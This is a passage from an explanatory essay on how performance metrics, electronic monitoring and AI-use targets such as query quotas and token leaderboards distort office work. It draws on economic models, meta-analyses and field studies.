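Gibbons's cost formula, unlike Holmström and Milgrom's, treats the two tasks as independent, so a bonus on the counted task doesn't encourage work on the uncounted one but doesn't take time from it either. Office work is generally closer to the analyst's day, in which an hour on one thing is an hour taken from another, so the 10% in the example may be generous.

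### When AI makes the counted work cheap

Generative AI reduces the effort needed to produce some kinds of output, such as written reports. Suppose that, with f and g as before, any given amount of counted work now takes the worker a quarter of the effort it did, while uncounted work takes as much effort as ever.

| | Bonus rate 1 | Bonus rate 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted output before AI | 1 | 3 |
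| Surplus before AI | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Counted output with AI | 4 | 12 |
| Surplus with AI | 2 | −6 |

At any bonus rate, the worker produces four times as much and the surplus, whether positive or negative, is four times as large. Rates below 2 therefore make more money than before, and rates above 2 lose more. Making output easier to produce magnifies the effects of good and bad incentives alike, so an employer could go years without noticing that a bonus was slightly harmful, then lose a lot of money on it after giving everyone an AI assistant.

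The measure of distortion also changes. Budde shows that cos²θ is correct only when the tasks are independent and equally costly, because distortion depends on how closely the worker's effort lines up with the ideal effort, and costs affect both. After the fall in cost, the best possible surplus in the example is 6.5 and the metric yields 2 of it, or 31% instead of 10%. The same metric now works better because counted work is a larger part of what is worth doing.

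A fourth report on the same question is rarely worth as much as the first, but this favourable result assumes that every unit has the same value. If each unit's value also fell to a quarter, the old best rate of 1 would lead to four units worth 1 in total at a cost of 2, leaving a surplus of −1.

AI also changes the uncounted work, since somebody has to find the mistakes in its output. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who can either submit an AI assistant's answer as it is or spend effort looking for errors. An employer might pay a bonus for correct answers, but as the AI improves, checking changes the result less often, so the bonus has to be larger to make checking worthwhile. If a worker needs an expected 5 in extra pay to check an answer, and checking catches half of all errors, the bonus has to be 50 per correct answer when the AI is wrong one time in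 five, and 500 when it is wrong one time in fifty. The paper builds on a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon, who found that under certain payment schemes the cost of maintaining human effort can grow rapidly as AI accuracy improves.

### Visible effort without a bonus

Many office workers produce plenty of countable work even though they have no bonus tied to any metric. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, explains this with a model that has no performance pay. Employers set each year's wage according to how able they think someone is, judging from past results, so workers have a reason to influence those results. These career concerns can help or harm the firm, depending on how closely the work that builds a reputation matches the work that earns the firm money.

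Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, combined career concerns with Baker's measure. They point out that a teacher who gets no bonus for test scores may still "teach to the test", because good scores suggest talent and can lead to a higher salary or a better class. In their equations, the career value of a metric adds directly to any bonus on it. If promotion prospects alone make each unit of the metric worth 3 to a worker, the outcome in the example above is the same as with a bonus of 3, and the surplus is −1.5. Since the employer in this case pays no bonus, it can't solve the problem by abolishing one.

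Kaarbøe and Olsen also include the ratchet effect, in which a good result this year leads to a tougher standard next year, which weakens the incentive to do well now. This suggests that Burawoy's machine operators had a more calculated reason to enforce an output ceiling on one another, which was to avoid a tougher standard.

*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) offers some evidence from how large law firms choose partners. Partners share the firm's income, so they want colleagues who are inclined to work very hard, and the most convenient indicator is a junior lawyer's billable hours. Each junior therefore has a reason to bill more than the others, and all of them work longer than is efficient. The data came from only two firms. The hours did bring in fees, so a visible measure can distort professional work even when the output is real and paid for.

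Visible effort can also work as a signal in the economist's sense, an action that conveys information because it is harder for some people than for others. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) applies this idea to job applications. Able workers find it easier to write a good proposal, so in equilibrium good proposals tend to come from able workers. Thorough reports have long signaled ability in the same way inside firms, whether or not anyone needed them.

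Measured output stops being a useful signal of ability and diligence once anyone can produce it with little effort. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), which models research assistants competing for academic careers, uses the term "effort laundering" for low-effort work that AI makes look like the product of ability. On tasks that AI can do, a weak, idle assistant becomes about as likely to produce high output as a strong, diligent one, so the employer cannot use output to tell them apart.

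Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, model applicants who can either study their field deeply or study it shallowly and use AI to write more papers. Recruiters see the number of papers and the result of an interview. Everyone who understands the field passes the interview, which catches a share τ of those who don't. Let W be the value of getting the job and δ the extra effort of deep study, in the same units. A deep student who is sure to be hired gets W − δ, while a shallow student passes with probability 1 − τ and can expect (1 − τ)W. Deep study is therefore worthwhile only if τW is at least δ. If the job is worth 10 and the extra effort is 4, the interview has to catch at least 40% of the people who don't understand the field.

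An interview that tests understanding encourages deep study only if recruiters act on the result. When output alone justifies a hire, they take everyone with a long list of papers, pass or fail, and nobody has a reason to study deeply however accurate the test is. If recruiters instead expect everyone to study shallowly, they read a pass as luck and hire no one, so an applicant who does study deeply gets no credit for it. In this model, caring about understanding isn't enough to bring it about. Pal and Park suggest that departments would have to commit together, in advance, to rewarding it.

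The paper is about universities, but a promotion committee that reads output counts and holds one interview a year has much the same information as a university does. The paper also assumes that people learn nothing when they use AI, which is too strong as a general claim. If an analyst learns a good deal from drafting with an assistant, counted output and understanding are more closely related than in the model.

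### Pride, repeated dealings and managers' judgement

Taken literally, these models overstate the damage, because they leave out several things that keep people doing uncounted work.

Professional pride is probably the most important motive for doing work that isn't measured. Jessica Hornig's social workers at UnitedHealth continued to sit with patients while their laptops recorded them as idle. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that firms can deliberately use such motives. In its model, the best policy is to hire managers who care more than the firm does about the poorly measured side of the job, and then tie their pay strongly to the well-measured side. Chaigneau offers this as a reason why companies committed to environmental and social goals may hire chief executives who believe in those goals yet barely tie their pay to them.

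Suppose the analyst gets satisfaction worth 2 an hour from careful checking, as well as the bonus of 2 an hour for reports. The two tasks are now equally attractive, so the analyst works ten hours and is content to split them evenly. The value is 20, against 16 with the fixed wage and no such satisfaction. With a bonus of 3, every hour would go to reports again, and with no bonus, the analyst would check all day and write nothing. Real people are less extreme, but an employer that raises a bonus because it trusts its staff's professionalism may be eroding that professionalism.

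Employers and employees also deal with each other for years, which makes informal promises possible. A manager can promise to reward good work that no contract could define, and will keep the promise if a reputation for fairness is worth more than the money saved by breaking it. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer well known for piece rates, paid workers for volume, but about half of their compensation was a bonus that depended on their supervisor's opinion of their cooperation, innovation and dependability.

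Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, show that subjective judgement can offset the distortion in an objective metric. But if the objective metrics are nearly perfect, informal promises become impossible to sustain, because a firm that broke its word could fall back on the metrics and do almost as well. Employers who install more precise monitoring might therefore weaken the trust that made people willing to do the unmonitored part of their work. This is an inference from the model, and it would be hard to test.

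Relying on managers' judgement creates distortions too. BT call-centre workers complained of managers who changed which statistics they watched. Anyone whose promotion depends on a manager's impression also has a reason to put effort into impressing that manager. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that a firm may do better to promote only on verifiable results, even when it has other information about who is most talented. This removes the reason to show off in ways that don't help the firm, but it also means the firm sometimes promotes the wrong person.

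### Why a firm might put up with gaming

A firm whose staff game a metric has not necessarily made a mistake. Suppose that only the first of two tasks has any value to the firm, so f = (1, 0), but both raise the metric equally, so g = (1, 1). The second task could be jiggling a mouse or splitting one report into three. The best bonus rate is ½, at which the worker puts half a unit of effort into each task, so half of all the effort is gaming. The surplus is 0.25. If nobody would do the useful task without a bonus, abolishing the bonus would reduce the surplus to 0, while perfect detection of gaming would raise it to 0.5. An employer should therefore pay for perfect detection only if it costs less than 0.25.

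Holmström and Milgrom remark that the best incentive balances the genuine work it brings out against the waste from manipulation. Firms seem to make some allowance for this. In *Performance Measure Properties*, Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2007) analysed incentive schemes for managers at car dealerships and found that dealerships put the most weight on the measures that were hardest to distort or manipulate. The dealerships also used rewards decided after the event, such as promotion or more autonomy, to deter manipulation, since a manager who had hit every number by dubious means could still be denied them.

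AI can upset this bargain because it may make gaming easier while leaving the useful work as hard as before. If the useless task in the example comes to take a quarter of the effort, a bonus rate of ½ still produces half a unit of useful work, but it now also produces two units of gaming instead of half a unit. The surplus falls from 0.25 to −0.125, so the bonus that was best before is now worse than none. The employer's best response is to cut the rate to 0.2, which leaves a surplus of only 0.1. Economists have to study monitored workers to find out how much easier gaming has become and how strongly people respond to a score, and both will differ from one workplace to another.

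## What monitoring does to the quality of work

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s, and two teams have pooled the results in meta-analyses, which combine the effects from many studies into an average. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, used 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and they found that it increases stress whatever form it takes. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 233 effects from 70 samples and came to much the same view. Their averages are correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

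| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behaviour means things like loafing online or wasting the employer's resources, as reported by workers or their colleagues.

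These effects are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that the average monitored person was more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored staff. Siegel and colleagues point out that people may experience such an effect for hours a day over many years. The performance result is more awkward for employers, because even at the top of the confidence interval, monitoring would move the average worker only from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

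Siegel and colleagues also analysed quality and quantity separately, and monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with each. Taken at face value, this counts against the theory of displaced effort, which predicts that quantity will rise at the expense of quality. It counts equally against buying monitoring software to increase output.

But the averages are a weak test of the theory. Of the 32 performance samples, 24 came from laboratories, where participants did tasks such as putting wooden pegs in a box for five minutes or folding paper aeroplanes. Many of these experiments attached no consequences to the results, so participants had little reason to sacrifice quality for a score. The field studies came mostly from call centres, and half of all the studies date from 2009 or earlier. An average of recorded performance also generally misses unrecorded work, which is where the damage should occur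 according to the theory. Siegel and colleagues add that researchers don't know how monitoring and performance pay affect each other, although that combination is most likely to distort effort.

Monitoring looks worse for workers in real jobs than in the laboratory. Its correlation with stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. It looks worse still when the system gives workers feedback on their results, as scores and dashboards do. With feedback, the correlation with stress was 0.27, compared with −0.02 without it, and the correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31, compared with −0.10. These feedback figures come from only four samples for stress and two for satisfaction.

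An average near zero can also hide gains in some workplaces and losses in others. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance varies across studies with a standard deviation of 0.10. If that variation is roughly bell-shaped, monitoring helps performance in nearly half of settings and harms it in the rest.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the larger 2023 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and task performance across 73 samples and 17,512 people. The 2023 analysis did not support a gain. In the 2020 data, the correlation was 0.01 when employers monitored the work itself, for example typing speed, and 0.19 when they monitored people's bodies or locations. Office software mostly monitors the work itself. More invasive monitoring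 went with worse performance than less invasive monitoring (−0.22), though only six samples compared the two. Transparency about monitoring went with greater satisfaction (0.38) and a stronger sense of fairness (0.22).

### A count of completed tasks

Dadon and Zultan (2023), in *Missing the forest for the trees*, designed an experiment to look for the kind of loss that doesn't show up in averages. They paired 166 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, with one as manager and the other as worker. In each round, the worker had 60 seconds to solve sums of three two-digit numbers with pen and paper. The manager earned money for every correct answer, saw an imperfect report on the worker, and then chose a bonus. Workers could skip a hard sum by entering any number, and the next sum appeared immediately.

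The two conditions differed only in the report managers received. Managers had a 50% chance of seeing the true number of correct answers, and otherwise saw a random number. In the "home" condition, the random number lay between 1 and 7, so entering wrong answers could not improve it. In the "office" condition, it could be as high as the total number of answers submitted, right or wrong, so workers could get a better report on average by quickly typing nonsense. Dadon and Zultan chose the labels because managers see more signs of busyness in an office, but they don't claim that the experiment captures every difference between home and office work.

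Their model shows how a count can change which tasks people choose. Suppose each sum takes between 0 and 1 units of time to solve, with all lengths equally likely, and the worker needs e units to judge how long it will take. The best strategy is to solve every sum that takes less than some cut-off time and skip the rest. The cut-off is √(2e) if only correct answers affect the report, and (√(8e + 1) − 1)/2 if the total does too.

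With e = 0.12, a value chosen here for illustration, the worker solves sums that take up to 0.49 units in the home condition and up to 0.20 in the office condition. In the office condition, the worker submits about 71% more answers than in the home condition but gets 30% fewer right. The extra answers don't come from working faster, since the model assumes that the worker can't speed up.

The students behaved similarly, but the effect was smaller. In the office condition they submitted about three more answers per round than the usual six or so, and got 0.37 fewer right, a drop of roughly 8%. Answer times clustered around two seconds and seven seconds. Dadon and Zultan classed 3,649 of the quick answers as skips, and only seven of those were correct. In the home condition, workers sensibly skipped mainly the harder sums. In the office condition they skipped more and were less selective, though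 the evidence for the latter is weaker and depends on the order of the conditions.

The main result also depended on the order of the two conditions. Workers who started with the count got more answers right after the experimenters removed it. Workers who started without it submitted more answers once the experimenters added it, but the number they got right fell by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. These students could pad their output in two seconds by entering a random number, but padding a monthly report takes an analyst much longer.

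Dadon and Zultan also review experiments that tied pay directly to the count. In one, by Hong and colleagues (2018), factory workers earned a piece rate for output above a threshold, and nobody could trace quality to an individual. Output rose and quality fell. Rubin and colleagues (2018) instead raised the payment for correct answers in a laboratory task, and participants submitted fewer answers but got more of them right. People responded to the reward in both experiments, so the choice of what to reward mattered a great deal.

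### Penalties for mistakes

People who resent being monitored can also do worse on the parts of their work that aren't monitored. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2013) hired 91 students for what looked like an ordinary university job. For €20, each student took home four boxes holding 780 euro coins worth €114.70, identified the value and country of origin of each coin, and returned them the next day at a time the student had chosen. The students could let their employer down by making careless mistakes, coming back late or stealing coins. Those in the monitored groups knew only that the employer would check one box for mistakes.

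| | No checks | Checks, €1 penalty | Checks, €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes allowed before the penalty | – | 10 | 2 |
| Average mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The small penalty made almost no difference to the quality of the work. The large one cut mistakes by about a third, mainly because fewer students did very careless work. The share who made no more than two mistakes barely moved, from 37% without checks to 35%.

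Students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely than unmonitored students to return the coins late. This measure is more reliable than the average delay, which a few very late students can distort. Extra care over the coins does not explain why the students facing the €1 penalty were late, since they made as many mistakes as the unmonitored group and reported working no longer. Belot and Schröder conclude that students were retaliating for being distrusted, in the way that would hurt them least. There was no penalty for lateness, while stealing would have weighed on their consciences and careless work might have cost them money.

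The study had about 30 students in each group and the delays were a few minutes long, so it does not show great harm. But offices depend on many small, unrecorded courtesies of the same kind, such as answering a colleague's question promptly, and monitored employees can stop offering them without affecting any score.

### Losses on the hardest tasks

Another field experiment tested whether control affects difficult work more than easy work. The researchers hired 693 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to extract five details from each of a set of lacrosse match pictures. Everyone first did 20 pictures for a flat dollar and could skip any picture by declaring it unreadable. For the next 20, about half the workers kept the same terms. The others would lose the dollar if they declared more than eight pictures unreadable.

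The limit was deliberately easy to evade, because a worker could accept a picture and then enter false details. Workers under the limit skipped fewer readable pictures, so a manager watching that number would have thought the limit was working. But their incorrect transcriptions rose by 16.8%, and they handled 5.5% fewer pictures correctly than they would have without it.

Correct work fell by 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures and by 8.3% on the middle third, but did not change significantly on the easiest third. The more conscientious workers, those who had spent longer than the median on the first 20 pictures when nobody was checking, produced 8.7% less correct work under the limit. The rest showed no significant fall.

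A 5.5% average could badly understate the loss in an office where the hard cases are worth the most. An unusual contract may need far more of a lawyer's knowledge than a routine one, but both count as one contract reviewed. The experiment is weaker evidence about controls that people cannot easily get round. The employer also imposed the control on people who had been working without it, and they may have read it as distrust. People who join a firm that already monitors everyone may react differently.

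### Monitoring with and without an explanation

If distrust is part of the problem, an explanation might help. Kala and Lyons (2025) tested this in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* by hiring people for data entry on an online labour market and tracking them with software. The trial had 434 workers and ran on Upwork, according to Clark's University of California San Diego news article, *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*.

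Kala and Lyons grouped the workers by initial productivity, then randomly varied whether tracking continued and whether the manager linked that decision to the worker's performance. The manager might tell a weak performer that tracking would continue because their output had been disappointing, or might give the same criticism and continue tracking without connecting the two.

Tracking had no significant effect on performance on average, but failing to explain the decision to keep or remove the tracker did. Clark reports that weak performers who had to keep the tracker without being told why produced about 17% less than those whose employer let them turn it off. Strong performers who lost the tracker without being told why also produced about 17% less than those who kept it.

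Resentment of surveillance cannot explain why strong performers did worse when they were not monitored. They may have taken the change to mean that nobody was paying attention any more, but that is a guess. They did not treat working unmonitored as a reward, since they reported no greater job satisfaction and said they would rather have had more money. The workers had taken a short job from a stranger, and employees who have known their manager for years may need less explanation for such a change, or may expect more. Still, the result fits the 2020 meta-analysis, in which monitoring without any stated purpose was not positively related to performance.

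### Where monitoring improved the work

Monitoring can deter some employees from cheating. In a field experiment, Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) varied how often a call-centre company checked its callers, who could increase their pay by reporting pledges that nobody had made. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, a significant share of the callers were "rational cheaters", who misbehave when the risk of being caught falls. A substantial proportion did not respond to the change in checking. Callers' responses were related to how well they thought the employer treated them, so a firm that treats its staff badly may need more monitoring, and may then mistake that need for proof that monitoring is always necessary.

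Monitoring can even improve work that isn't directly paid for. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with remote workers in Kenya. Making the monitors' activity more visible, without changing the pay or the technology, improved the workers' performance on parts of the job that carried no direct payment. Belot and Schröder found the opposite with punctuality. One possible reason for the difference is that the Kenyan workers were already monitored, so the greater visibility showed them that somebody was looking at their work, whereas the German students learned that their employer expected them to be careless.

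Other favourable evidence is correlational. *The Invisible Eye*, a pair of field studies, found that employees had better call-quality scores when their assessments were closer together. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time. Monitoring was associated with better performance whether it was meant to develop staff or prevent misconduct, and employees' confidence in their own abilities accounted for part of the link. Such studies can't rule out that better-run firms both monitor more and have better staff.

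Skilled professionals can also respond well to measurement. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment by Gosnell and colleagues (2020) in which airline captains used less fuel, especially when they had a specific target to meet. Fuel use is an unusually good metric because the airline wants to reduce it and captains can hardly fake the savings.

Dadon and Zultan describe a study by Manthei and Sliwka (2019), who found that giving bank branch managers objective performance measures increased profits overall. In small branches, however, sales of investment products rose while sales of loans, which were more profitable, fell. The bank already monitored loans, so the new figures drew attention to a less valuable product. Staff in large branches specialised more, and the trade-off did not appear there. An analyst who has to fit both writing and checking into the same day is in a similar position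 to a small branch.

Monitoring by conversation seems to avoid some of this. In another field experiment, store managers had to report regularly in meetings on what they had done to increase profits, and profits rose by about 7%. Performance pay alone produced no significant gain, and the benefit of the meetings disappeared when managers received both. Surveys and records of the meetings suggested that performance pay made managers rely more on themselves and so gain less from the conversations.

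In the successful cases, employers mostly checked something they cared about, such as whether a pledge was genuine or how well a call had gone. Such checks are much harder to run on legal advice or research.

### Appearance and substance in professional offices

The quality of work can fall even when everybody follows the rules, as it did among US patent examiners. An examiner decides whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent, and the United States Patent and Trademark Office allots a certain number of hours for each application, with fewer hours after a promotion. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tracked individual examiners through promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them as their time shrank. The additional patents were of below-average quality. Rejecting an application properly means searching for earlier inventions and writing out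 an argument, so granting it can be quicker. The examiners did not need to deceive anyone, and an office that looked only at the number of finished applications would have seen no problem. Competitors later had to work around the weak patents or challenge them in court.

Activity can also grow while output per hour falls. Dadon and Zultan discuss research by Gibbs and colleagues (2023) on an Asian IT company whose staff moved to home working during the pandemic. Software on their devices recorded their hours and work patterns in detail. Staff worked longer overall, but they spent more time in many short meetings, had fewer long stretches of uninterrupted work, and produced less per hour. Dadon and Zultan think the tracking gave people more ways to signal effort, which would explain why productivity fell here when it had risen in some earlier trials of home working. The explanation is plausible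 but untested. The pandemic also changed many other things, and people working apart may need more meetings even if nobody counts them.

Erin Reid's (2015) study of a consulting firm shows that people can appear to work more than they do without their work suffering. The firm expected staff to be available for work at almost any hour. Some of the men Reid interviewed quietly arranged lighter schedules, for instance by finding local clients to cut down on travel, and let their managers assume that they worked as much as everyone else. The firm rated them as highly as colleagues who did work the long hours. People who openly asked for a lighter schedule tended to get worse evaluations for it. If the managers' ratings were any guide to the work, the extra hours added little to it.

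In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people from its wealth and investment management business. Its disclosures to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, gave the reason as simulating keyboard activity to create the impression of work. Cheap devices and programs can do this by moving a mouse or pressing keys while nobody is at the desk. The disclosures did not establish whether the employees had neglected their clients or had finished their work and wanted to look busy. Monitoring keyboard activity would not reveal which was true, and it would also fail to identify somebody who typed all day to no purpose.

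## Targets for using AI and how employees meet them

Many employers now track their staff's AI use, much as others track keyboard activity. An AI-use target is an amount of AI use that a firm requires or rewards, measured in queries, tokens or spending. Some firms fine people who miss the target, while others only publish a ranking.

Firms set targets for using AI mainly because they have paid for tools that many employees ignore. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, which found that 55% of workers used AI for work less than once a month. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. People whose jobs suit AI probably took it up first, so the rest may have less to gain, though an executive may conclude from these figures that they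 need a push.

Employees have reasons to avoid using AI. Learning a new tool takes time, their existing routines work well enough, and someone who shows that AI can do their job may worry about losing it. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, argues in Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) that most people won't try something new without an incentive.

Ideally, a firm would reward only useful AI use, but it can rarely tell what a particular query was worth. It can easily count queries and tokens, because the software logs them automatically. *Trapped in 'performative AI'* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 5,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and Canada by Section, a company that sells AI training. The survey found that 85% of them were not using AI in any way that delivered measurable value.

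### A quota of 200 queries a month

The best evidence on how employees respond to a target comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company that it calls MedTech Corp., which has about 9,000 workers. On 1 March 2025 the company made an internal AI assistant available to its non-production staff, who work in sales, research, technical support and administration. The assistant used DeepSeek's language models, adapted to the firm's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

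By the end of March, only 14.8% of employees had submitted a query to it. The chief executive's office then ordered all non-production staff, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month, or nine to ten per working day. Employees who missed the target once got a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. About four in ten had still never submitted a query after three months under the threat of a fine.

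Employees who used the AI assistant tended to stop at the target of 200 queries a month. Among people who used it at all in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5% submitted more than 220. Queries were also concentrated late in the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few accounted for 7 or 8%. The needs of the work itself probably don't explain these patterns.

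Gong and colleagues also had the full text of every query. They counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one that the same person had sent earlier that month, or if it was personal or off-task. To classify relevance to work, they gave a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the query and the employee's position, branch and department, but not the date, the target in force or the employee's performance. Three people also classified 1,000 randomly chosen queries. Cohen's kappa between the model's classifications and their majority view was 0.815, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

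By this test, 31% of queries under the 200 target were repeated or off-task. One employee asked for a groom's wedding speech, and another asked whether cooking fish in an air fryer would destroy the omega-3. The 31% could understate padding, because the test counted a slightly reworded repeat as new and could count a query as work if it contained a single term from the employee's field. It could also overstate padding, since people sometimes repeat a question hoping for a better answer. But the repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline, which fits padding better.

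### What happened when the firm halved the target

Branches complained that producing 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100 without having looked at what employees were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a guideline and waited for further instructions. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight more between August and December, and the other 15 were still enforcing 200 at the end of the year.

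This confusion made it possible to estimate the effect of the lower target with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that queries per person fell from 100 to 60 in branches that switched and from 100 to 90 in branches that had not. The fall of 10 would probably have happened anyway, so the lower target accounts for the other 30. Gong and colleagues apply the same idea to every employee and month with the equation

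Y = α + λ + β·L + ε

Y is the number of queries an employee makes in a month, α is that employee's usual level, λ is the effect of anything that affected the whole firm that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. L is 1 if the employee's branch has switched to the lower target and 0 if it hasn't, so β is the effect of switching.

The method assumes that the branches would have followed similar trends if none had switched. The switching dates weren't random, since they depended on how local human resources teams read the memo. Branches that eventually switched had averaged 88 queries per employee a month before the cut, compared with 67 in the branches that never did, though with so few branches this gap could be chance. The estimate would be biased by a difference in trends, not levels, and Gong and colleagues found no sign of differing trends before the switch. They also shuffled the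 switching dates among branches 1,000 times. The resulting estimates centred on zero, and the real estimates for total queries, low-quality queries and sales lay far from them. These checks can't exclude a change that coincided with the switch, such as a new branch manager who passed on the memo promptly and also ran the sales team better.

The table gives the estimated effect of the lower target on monthly queries per employee, separately for people who submitted between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target and for everyone else.

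| Type of query | All employees | People who had been near 200 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −39.3 | −12.9 |
| New and work-related | −2.7 | −20.0 | +14.3 |
| Total | −28.7 | −59.3 | +1.4 |

Total queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The average change in work-related queries was too small to distinguish from zero, though the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14 per person to a gain of 7. But people who had been working to the old target dropped about 20 work-related queries a month, some of which may have been useful and some padding on a work topic, while everyone else submitted about 14 more. Across all employees, queries with the highest relevance score, which concern a specific daily task and include details such as the product and customer, rose by 11.5 per person.

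Some padding continued under the lower target, with 18% of queries still repeated or off-task and 11% of active users submitting exactly 100. But a quarter now submitted more than 110, so the target no longer determined how much they used the assistant.

Gong and colleagues could measure individual performance only for just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. Those salespeople's monthly sales also rose by about 7% after the target fell, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 15%. The estimate stayed close to 7% whichever branch the researchers left out.

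Sales may have risen because the salespeople gained time, made better use of the assistant, or avoided a month-end rush that had been crowding out their real work. The data can't separate these explanations, and the size of the 7% gain is somewhat surprising. In the same data, each additional repeated or off-task query was associated with 0.025% lower sales. The salespeople cut about 28 of these a month, which would account for a gain of about 0.7%, a tenth of the total. Unless the 7% is an overestimate, most of the improvement must have come from something that the number of queries doesn't capture, such as relief from the month-end rush.

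The study covers one firm, and Gong and colleagues don't know whether employees used the answers they received or how the lower target affected the work of engineers or administrators. No branch tried a target of 50 or abolished the target, so the results can't show which level would have been best.

### Token leaderboards

Several American technology companies encouraged employees to use AI by showing them how their use compared with their colleagues', usually measured in tokens. This practice led to the word "tokenmaxxing", which means using as many tokens as possible to look productive or committed to AI.

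The best-known leaderboard was at Meta, where an employee built it without being asked and named it "Claudeonomics" after Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It covered the company's more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 token users, and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, cites reporting by The Information that usage on the board exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion.

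Those totals came from the dashboard, but journalists guessed at the costs. Munis calculated that the top user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. The same price would put the whole company's bill at about $300 million. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely estimated $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and thought Meta might have paid $100 million or more after discounts.

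Microsoft has had a similar leaderboard since January 2026. According to Gergely, the top five included some of the company's most senior engineers, a group that had generally written little code before, and the top 20 included vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings. AI agents may have let these people build software again, but a ranking by tokens doesn't show whether they were doing that or running agents for show. Roytburg, citing a Financial Times report, writes that Amazon employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard.

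The detailed descriptions of how people inflated their numbers come from anonymous employees. An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely about three methods:

- asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, which was ten times slower
- having AI prototype a feature that the engineer never intended to build, then throwing it away
- using an AI agent for work that would have been much faster by hand, and watching it fail

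This engineer was fairly new to the company and wanted only to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to reach the top of the board. Engineers at Meta said that colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens and produced little or nothing. One engineer linked some of the company's outages to careless AI-generated code.

At Salesforce, a widget on employees' computers showed their spending on AI programming tools beside the minimum expected, which at one point was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Another tool showed what every colleague had spent. A Salesforce engineer said that some people asked AI to build products unrelated to their jobs, while many looked up their colleagues' spending and tried to spend slightly more than the average. If enough people try to beat the average, it keeps rising, as the standard does in other rankings, without anyone doing more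 useful work.

These accounts show how employees can inflate a token count, but they come from a few engineers who chose to speak to a journalist, so they can't show how many people do it. The 31% figure from MedTech Corp is much more reliable, but it may not apply to Silicon Valley. The Chinese employees had to type or paste each query, whereas an agent can consume tokens for hours while its user does something else. But the fine at MedTech Corp probably gave people a stronger reason to cheat than a leaderboard did.

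### What companies said about performance reviews

Amazon told employees that their token counts would not affect their performance reviews. Several told the Financial Times that they still worried managers were watching the numbers, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. The worry is reasonable, because the person writing the review can look up the counts, which makes the promise to ignore them hard to believe. Career concerns can also lead people to try to raise a measure even when no bonus depends on it.

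Meta linked AI to reviews more openly. Munis reports that Janelle Gale, its head of human resources, said in 2025 that Meta would expect "AI-driven impact" from its staff the following year, and that in January 2026 the company changed its review system to offer its highest performers bonuses of 200% or more. Impact is a much better thing to reward than tokens, but it is harder to prove, so a cautious employee might have increased their token use as well.

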